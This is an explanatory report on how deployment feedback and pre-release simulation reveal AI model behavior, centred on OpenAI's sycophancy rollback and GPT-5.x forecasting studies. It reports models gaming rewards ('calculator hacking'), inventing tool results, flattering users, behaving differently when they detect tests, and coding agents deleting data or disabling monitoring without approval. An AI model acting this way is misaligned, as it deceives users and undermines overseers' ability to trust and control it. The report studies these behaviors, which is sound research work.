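# Does feedback from deployed AI systems change what their developers believe about them?

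## How a developer's belief about a model can be observed

Deployment feedback is information about an AI model's behavior from its use or examination after the developer has finished its own pre-release tests. The models are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, computer code or actions in response to what a person writes. Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google develop and release them. These companies receive feedback as usage data, complaints, reports from security researchers, outside evaluations, news stories and lawsuits. The feedback often changes their products. It is harder to establish whether it also changes what they believe about the models' risks, how long that takes, and why they give some feedback little weight. To answer these questions, an outsider first needs a way to tell what a company believes.

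A developer has to form beliefs about its own model because nobody writes the model's behavior line by line. The company trains the model on a great deal of text, then trains it further (post-training) by rating sample answers and adjusting the model toward the ones that score well. The developer has to observe how the resulting model behaves, and that behavior can change with every update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in the year after May 2024, and each involved new post-training.

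### Before release

An unusually plain account of how a developer makes up its mind is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published that May after it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. At that time a candidate model went through four kinds of check:

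- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. No real users take part, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model.
- Spot checks by experts. Experienced model designers talked with the candidate at length and judged whether it felt right, a procedure the company informally called "vibe checks".
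- Safety evaluations. These covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models they also covered possible help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.
- Small A/B tests, in which a few real users received the candidate and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used it.

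A test result or concern is launch-blocking if it is enough to stop a release. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations were launch-blocking, and they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (the confident invention of false statements) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block releases. Its launch process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the April update felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no rule for weighing their unease against good scores and ratings, and it launched the update. It has since committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when the A/B results look good.

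The company checked its view of misuse, where a person sets out to do harm, with tests that could stop a launch. It based its view of misalignment, where a model behaves in ways its developer and users don't intend, on scores and impressions that could not stop a launch.

Better tests would not have entirely closed the gap between test results and real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why pre-release results mispredict real use: the tests cover too little, their prompts are unlike ordinary ones, and models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, adds that a model can give quite different outputs to the same input, so passing a test once does not guarantee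 passing it again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.

### What comes in after release

Channels of deployment feedback differ a good deal in what a developer could learn from them, even with perfect attention to all of them.

Telemetry is the data that a developer collects automatically from a model in use, such as conversation samples, ratings and monitor alerts. It is especially useful because a developer can take a random sample of production traffic (the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles) and estimate how often a behavior occurs, not just that it can occur. However, a person or an auditing program has to recognize the behavior as a problem before anyone can count it.

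Ratings and complaints show what users noticed and disliked. They are poor evidence of harms that users enjoy or that affect other people.

Outsiders who deliberately look for flaws give developers a different kind of evidence. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not have harmed anyone yet, whereas an incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A flaw report shows the developer that a failure is possible and, at best, how to reproduce it, but gives almost no information about how common it is. Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a defined scope. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot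 find all the critical flaws themselves, particularly once people use a system in settings its makers never considered.

A third-party evaluation is an assessment of a model, or of a developer's risk claims, by a body outside the developer. How much it can reveal depends on the evaluator's access. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. With some exceptions, it calls for giving independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to the written reasoning it produces before answering, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use that last version to find out what the model would do if its safeguards failed, which ordinary users mostly cannot do.

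Sometimes a journalist, a government, or a company whose servers an AI agent has entered notices an event before the developer does. Such events can reveal consequences outside the developer's own systems. Lawsuits differ from other sources because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages, so they may produce evidence of what the developer knew and when, as well as what the model did.

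Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed systems by what is monitored: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people and the system interact, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Interaction with people made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which they say may mean that researchers have neglected it. Sycophancy falls in this category, so a developer that wanted to monitor for it after release may have had fewer published methods to draw on than one monitoring for attacks.

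### How far a signal should move a belief

A signal is evidence for a flaw to the extent that it is more probable if the flaw exists than if it does not. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. The odds of the flaw after the signal are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that an update has a serious behavioral flaw, which is odds of 1 to 19. Its expert testers then report unease, which is four times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 4 to 19, a chance of about 17%. A small group of users then gives the update good ratings. If the developer treats those ratings as five times as likely without the flaw as with it, the odds fall to 4 to 95, or about 4%. This is slightly below the original 5%, so the ratings have more than offset the testers' warning.

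Everything turns on whether the ratings deserve that five. They do if users who met the flaw would have marked the update down. If the flaw is something users cannot detect in a short trial, good ratings are just as probable with it as without it, the ratio is one, and the chance stays at 17%. It could even rise. Where the flaw consists in pleasing people too much, good ratings are if anything a symptom, and OpenAI did write afterwards that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. (The multiplication also assumes that the two signals are independent once one knows whether the flaw is there. That is seldom quite true.)

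Two developers with the same data can therefore honestly arrive at 4% and 17% because they disagree about what a rating means. This matters for judging whether feedback changed a belief. By the time a bad launch is over, everyone can see the flaw, so the belief that ought to change is often the ratio rather than the estimate for that flaw. OpenAI revised a ratio of this sort, at least on paper, when it concluded that it should be critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing.

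### Reading belief from the outside

In this report, a developer's belief about a model's behavior means what its forecasts, risk reports, launch decisions and rules show it to believe. No developer publishes its likelihood ratios, and outsiders can't observe private opinion inside a company, which may not even have a single opinion. Still, attributing beliefs and intentions to organizations lets people predict and explain what those organizations do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* treats this as some evidence, though not proof, that the attributions aren't simply false.

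Documents alone do not show what a developer believes about a model, because a company can write that it takes testers' unease seriously and launch despite it every time. In 1974 the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished a person's "espoused theory" from their "theory-in-use", which can be inferred from what the person does. TECFA's *Double Loop Learning (C. Argyris)* has a short summary.

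A developer's decision to release a model depends on both how risky it believes the model is and how much risk it will accept, so an outsider cannot infer the belief from the decision alone either. If the developer in the invented example goes ahead, it may have put the chance of a flaw at 4%, or put it at 17% and thought that acceptable. The decision to release is evidence of the developer's estimate only if the company fixed its tolerance beforehand. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that the European code lets developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but requires them to define it in advance, so they cannot adjust it to suit a launch.

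### Where monitoring enters OpenAI's risk assessment

OpenAI (2026) announced a document of this kind, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how the company handles its most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes several formal ways for the company to use information from after release in its judgments.

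OpenAI's risk analysis draws on evidence from deployment, including post-release monitoring, insights from other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents, as well as on pre-release evaluations and expert advice. The company also relies on automated detection, human review and investigations after launch to check its safeguards and find out whether it needs further measures. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may well do more good than testing before release for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. It treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do in the world, so later evidence can raise the estimate.

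The most useful passages for an outside observer concern OpenAI's written justification for releasing a model. Before it releases a covered model, OpenAI is supposed to record why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. If it later has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for acceptance has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident, it carries out a new assessment and updates its Model Report, the risk document that goes to the EU's AI Office. It also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an update, with exceptions such as when a more capable release is due within a month.

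The duty to update applies only to models that fall under the EU AI Act. The framework does not set a number of complaints or a rate of misbehavior that would reopen an assessment; whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control over a model. A chatbot that flatters people would probably not qualify, so complaints about flattery have to be considered in the ordinary launch review. The public also sees less than the AI Office does. It sees only system cards, in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release, and any summaries the developer publishes.

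### Five dates and four levels of response

The speed of a developer's response is easier to observe than its beliefs, if one separates five dates: the first signal, the developer's awareness of it, the first mitigation, the change of a rule or process, and public disclosure. The date of awareness is especially important. Under the European code, a developer must first report a serious incident within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so an unread complaint in a support queue does not start it. OpenAI's framework lists sources from which the company might learn of an incident (automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, reporting forms, regulators, the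 press), but a company can take a long time to connect a message from one of them with a fault in a model.

What the developer then does can reach four levels:

1. A fix to the product. The company withdraws an update, rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives, or blocks a type of request.
2. A new test, so that the company checks for the behavior before the next release.
3. A changed rule, under which the behavior, or the type of evidence that revealed it, counts in launch decisions as it did not before.
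4. A changed published estimate of risk, in a system card or a risk report.

A quick fix alone is very weak evidence of what a developer believes. A company will roll back a bad update if it now thinks its tests are missing something, but also if it thinks it had an unlucky week and wants the bad press to stop. Because a rollback is about equally likely in both cases, it should barely change an outside observer's view of what the company believes. A new test is better evidence because it takes effort and makes little sense unless the company expects the problem to return. But if the test can't block a launch, the company may only be using it to monitor the problem.

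The best evidence would be an estimate that the developer recorded before the signal, a different estimate after it, and a stated reason linking the two. Nearly this much is required under the European code, since an updated Model Report must include a changelog describing how and why it changed. Forecasts that a company freezes before looking at the results, as Williams and colleagues did for one OpenAI model, also provide a baseline. Without such records, one can look for a decision that the old rule would not have produced, such as holding back a launch solely because testers were uneasy. Outsiders rarely hear about launches that did not happen, so the public record probably makes developers look less responsive than they are.

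An apparent change in a developer's beliefs may have causes other than feedback from deployment. A risk estimate may rise because the new model is more capable, regardless of what users reported about the old one. A rule may change because a legislature required it. OpenAI, for example, reviews its framework at least once a year and considers changes in law and incidents elsewhere in the industry, among other factors. A developer may also have good reason to keep its estimate after receiving feedback. If it predicted a failure in one in ten thousand conversations and then observed that rate, leaving the estimate unchanged is not a sign of stubbornness.

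## Forecasts made before release and checked against real use

If a developer records how often it expects a new model to misbehave and later measures the actual rate, an outsider can compare the developer's belief directly with the facts. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026 that reasons in writing before it answers. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior and later measured them in real conversations. They also worked out what their method would have predicted for earlier models in the GPT-5 series.

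### How the simulation works

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Sample openings. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate the reply. The candidate model writes the next answer, in an environment as close to the real product as they can make it.
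3. Audit. An automated pipeline searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Freeze the estimates. For each category the researchers fix a grader, which is another model with written instructions. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. Measure again. After release they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

Because the openings are a random sample of ordinary use, the researchers can read the forecast straight off the count. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Most safety tests can't provide such a number, since their makers chose the prompts for being difficult. On the other hand, the method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it misses any change in how people write to a new model. (Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the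 estimates in early experiments.)

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work.

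### Measuring the error

For most comparisons, the researchers used the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1. If one rate is 20 per 100,000 and the other is 50, the error is 2.5, whichever is the forecast. Because the measure depends only on the ratio, forecasting 2 per 100,000 when the real rate is 5 also gives an error of 2.5, although far fewer conversations are involved. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added half an event to each count and one to the sample size.

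They compared the simulation with two other forecasting methods. The first was Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers nine of the content categories. OpenAI uses this benchmark in its launch decisions, according to its announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The second was the previous-rate baseline, which uses the old model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new one.

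### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Simulation did best at predicting direction. In the nine content categories, there were 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model had failed any test prompts, so it predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was still better, with 9 of 10 correct compared with 7 of 10, but that is very few cases. Across all 20 categories, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the large changes.

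These percentages depend on hindsight, because a developer about to launch knows which changes the simulation predicts but not which rates will change a lot. In the study's published figures for the same nine categories, simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. That record is good enough for a large predicted change to deserve attention.

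The forecast rates also correlated with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But the most common behaviors are more than a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, so a forecaster can get much of that correlation just by knowing which behaviors are common and which are rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

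The individual categories differ much more. These are some of the results that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, as flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
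| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted the tripling of false statements about tools. It missed the rise in replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, probably the error that would most worry someone reviewing a launch.

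The researchers' primary hypothesis, registered in advance, was that simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. With K flagged replies among N, a forecast p scores −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. They averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the 20 categories, then recalculated that average for every way of swapping the two methods within categories. If simulation were clearly better, few swaps would favor it as much as the real data did. About 66% did (p = 0.66), so the researchers found no support for their hypothesis. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories.

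This score gives most weight to common behaviors, and a few categories largely determine the result. Simulation did much better on false statements about tools, worse by about as much on fabricated facts (where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise), and worse by a little over half that amount on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the average would favor simulation. The researchers had also made a transcription error when registering the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, entering 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it changed the comparison from leaning toward simulation (p = 0.20) to leaning slightly against it.

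The figures above come from forecasts that OpenAI did not have when it decided to launch the model. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, which they describe as before the release, although the model's system card is dated March 5. They then improved the simulation and registered the second set, the one used above, on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not convincingly beat either the previous rate (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The second set clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, which made them harder to beat. The simulation still did better (p = 0.047), but because the correction came so late, the researchers don't count the final result as confirmation.

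### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 Thinking, from November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training in a way its trainers did not intend. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the model misrepresents what it did, and a user may think the answer rests on sources when it doesn't.

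OpenAI knew about the behavior well before GPT-5.4, had published research on it, and included it in the simulation. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 11.0 for GPT-5.2, which suggested that the problem was disappearing. The real rate turned out to be 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. Since the model and the openings were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from there. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging, since a developer can fix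 its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next month. But a forecast can look precise and still be badly wrong for a reason unrelated to the model.

The same behavior, calculator hacking, provides the study's only positive evidence that the audit can find something new. The researchers ran the audit on a simulated launch of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed the behavior before release. The simulated replies evidently contained the behavior, and the pipeline could detect it. But this was a single case, the behavior was relatively common, and the researchers already knew about it. The result therefore doesn't show how often the audit would miss a rarer or subtler fault, or whether a busy team would have taken the finding seriously in November 2025. OpenAI's announcement accurately says in one passage that the audit "would have surfaced" the behavior,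 but another passage incorrectly says the method "was able to surface" it before release.

An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers calculated that they would probably have noticed anything more frequent than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses a behavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Both the simulation and the audit would almost certainly miss a failure occurring once in ten million conversations.

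### What the old model's rate is worth

The previous-rate baseline uses only telemetry. It counts how often the last model did something and forecasts the same rate for the new one. Over all 20 categories, it was about as accurate as simulation, which replays conversations through the new model. It did well mainly because GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2. In nine categories the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the old rate was the better forecast in six of them. In the 11 categories that changed more, simulation was more accurate in eight. Some of that advantage is automatic, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when the change is large.

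A developer that keeps good counts therefore has a sensible starting estimate for its next model with very little extra work, and it should have a reason before departing far from that estimate. All the numerical forecasts in the study depended on telemetry. The simulation used openings taken from it, and the researchers needed past production rates to convert Challenging Prompts scores into predicted frequencies.

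The old rate can't be used to predict a behavior that the old model didn't have, so it would have been useless for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1. Using it also means treating the old model's behavior as one number, but in the typical category the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between one model and its successor. Part of this variation may come from changes that OpenAI made to the product during those weeks, such as new standing instructions to the model. Still, a developer that sees a rate jump after a launch can't assume that the new model caused it.

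One compromise is to start with the old rate and use the simulation only to estimate the change. For harassment, simulated GPT-5.4 misbehaved 0.97 times as often as simulated GPT-5.2, and 0.97 times the real old rate of 56.0 is about 54. The real new rate was 63.4, so this is closer than the direct forecast of 36.5. Across the nine content categories, by a rough calculation from the published figures, the average error (a geometric mean) is about 1.6 for the old rate, 1.5 for the direct forecast and 1.4 for the combination. Nine categories are too few to prove much, but OpenAI has moved in this direction. The predicted changes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) come from comparing two simulations, so faults common to both largely cancel.

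### Why ordinary tests mislead

One reason to use real openings is that models can distinguish most tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, including private ones that it was unlikely to have seen in training. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that it misclassified, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

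A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In 1.2–26.8% of samples from the alignment tests, the model stated that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about graders or oversight more generally, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62–76% of the alignment-test samples and 0.12% of real conversations.

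Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking, which would make the developer too confident. The opposite bias can also occur, if a model is careless because it mistakes a real system for a toy one. In either case, running more tests of the same kind could make the developer more certain but no more accurate.

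Realism is harder to achieve for agents, which act through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other services, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 internal coding tasks by asking a judge model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. When the simulator had little information, the judge picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original record, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

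Later models may erode this advantage. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI prefers other evidence of realism because several models had produced that traffic. It notes that a judge still mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, and that Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol even in tasks where neither showed awareness. The second comparison is useful only if models that suspect a test write down their suspicion. One commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues names tool errors and unexpected file changes as triggers for such remarks in both simulated and real use, so a remark doesn't always indicate a poor simulation.

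Conventional tests of Astra were less informative. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the three-day testing period, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehavior it saw substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

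Outsiders can run the same kind of simulation if they have realistic conversations to start from. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older ChatGPT models, which users could access for free in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write the last reply in each. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Simulations using the public conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

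This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Given the public openings, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the old conversations contained no calculator hacking. An outside group with these data could in principle have found the behavior. Individual estimates can still be far off, by up to about a factor of 11 even among the closest 95%.

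The public data are weakest for tasks where models do the most on their own. Sheahan and Carroll found raw errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tool use as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which matters when the fault depends on what the model knew. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty.

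Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether this is because ordinary chat reveals something about high-stakes behavior or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also concede that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models.

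Only OpenAI could check how accurate the public data were, because only OpenAI had the real rates. Outsiders can make the same kind of forecasts for other companies' models, but they can't score those forecasts until the companies publish comparable figures.

### Whether a forecast has changed a release

OpenAI says it has used insights from simulation to inform "mitigations and deployment decisions", but it doesn't name any of those decisions. The parts of its system cards that report simulations, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, don't describe any launch that a forecast delayed, restricted or stopped.

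OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presented the forecasts as a pilot, used mainly to check for worrying deterioration. If the figures had looked worse, OpenAI would have investigated further and updated its assessment "more cautiously", but the card does not say what rate would have prompted this. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI suspected that its procedure for removing personal information was causing false alarms. That may be right, but the GPT-5.4 forecast for fabricated facts had been less than half the real rate, so the known errors gave no particular reason to expect an overestimate.

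Forecasts had become a regular part of OpenAI's system cards by GPT-5.6, in July 2026, and two of the forecasts in that card were unfavorable. Based on simulation, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would be 40% more common than under GPT-5.5, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It judged that the rate remained low, the model met its safety bar, and the result did not materially change the overall risk. OpenAI also predicted that the model, working as a coding agent inside the company, would more often take serious actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring. When it monitored real internal use, it found increases of similar size. In one case the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, and ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

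OpenAI predicted that the model would behave worse, confirmed this in its own traffic and released the model anyway, on the grounds that the absolute rates were low. It advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks, and made the behavior a major focus of research for later models. OpenAI may well have believed the forecast and accepted the risk. But the card doesn't give a rate that would have blocked the release, so an outsider can't tell how much worse the forecast would have had to be.

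Errors in the forecasts have changed OpenAI's forecasting method more than they have changed its launches. OpenAI now compares one simulation with another and publishes an estimate of how faithful its simulated environment is. It acknowledges that occasional large errors make the method less trustworthy for deployment decisions, since a predicted rise may be an artifact. OpenAI changed the pipeline so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check that model's forecasts against real use, but it has promised to prioritize making such checks possible in future cards. It put harassment at about 56 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.5 in the April card and at 8.6 under GPT-5.6 Sol in the July card. Most of that difference presumably comes from the measurement, because OpenAI found no significant change between the two models when it simulated both in the same way.

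OpenAI introduced a stricter rule with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, under which alignment evaluations can block a model even from use inside the company. OpenAI links its tighter internal controls to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to an incident that July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

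## What usage data reveals to developers

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehavior that the company had already named. Finding a fault nobody has thought of is harder. Staff can read only a tiny fraction of conversations, so they need some clue about which ones to examine.

### Following users' reactions

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026), a researcher at OpenAI, used changes in users' mood to look for misalignment, on the theory that people react when a model fails them, sometimes without realizing that anything is wrong. Sheahan had reasoning models judge past ChatGPT conversations. The models looked for conversations where the user's sentiment got worse, tried to work out whether ChatGPT had done something misaligned that might explain it, and quoted evidence from the text. They then grouped their diagnoses by theme. Sheahan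 used sentiment only to choose conversations, not as a training target, which is sensible because a model trained to keep people cheerful could easily become sycophantic.

Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That difference helps a search for violations, but only modestly. Suppose that sentiment worsens in 5% of conversations, and that 2% of those and 1% of the others contain a violation. (These rates are invented because Sheahan doesn't publish the real ones.) Out of 100,000 conversations, the 5,000 with worsening sentiment would contain 100 violations and the rest would contain 950. Someone who read only those 5,000 would find violations twice as fast but miss about nine in ten of them. A judge that has just seen a user get angry may also be more likely to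 blame the model, which could explain part of the difference.

Developers can learn things from a user's reaction that they have no other way to learn. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request was unclear about whether the macro should clear cells in particular columns or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed the rows, without asking first or providing a backup. The user ran it and, surprised and annoyed, reported that it had deleted all their data. A grader who saw only the request and the code might well have passed the answer.

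In another conversation, a user wanted help rewriting a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had cautioned against asking for money but then wrote a polished version. The judges picked out this conversation because the user's increasingly intense pleas for money looked like distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The likely victim took no part in the conversation, and the judges might have missed a calmer scammer.

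More capable models were better judges. Sheahan tested them on a mix of real conversations and red-teaming examples in which problems were deliberately made more common than in ordinary traffic. The judges rated severity from 0 to 7, and human experts provided the reference ratings. GPT-5's ratings agreed most with the experts', followed by those of o3, an earlier reasoning model, and then the still older o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real problems that the judge flags). Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this type of audit, and expects detection to keep improving. That may be right, but the audited models will also improve, and their mistakes may become harder to spot.

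It isn't clear that the method found any kind of misbehavior that OpenAI didn't already know about. The judges found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions. People had already made similar comments on social media, and OpenAI's release notes and internal tests were consistent with them. Sheahan offers this agreement as a sanity check. It is a good one because nobody had told the judges which faults to look for, but it works by recovering known answers. Most of the published examples also break existing clauses of the Model Spec, such as the one about asking clarifying questions. The evidence that the method finds new instances of known faults is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it finds new kinds of fault. Sheahan suggests using the results to find gaps in the Model Spec and to direct safety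 research, but doesn't name a rule, test or launch that the results changed.

According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI found that automated review of the coding agents it uses internally flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others they had not.

### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic studies how people use Claude, its family of models, with a tool that keeps researchers from reading the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) described the tool, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of advice a person is seeking, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The software groups similar answers, and the researcher sees only the categories and their percentages. Tamkin and colleagues intended the tool partly for safety work, including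 detecting coordinated abuse and unexpected problems around launches.

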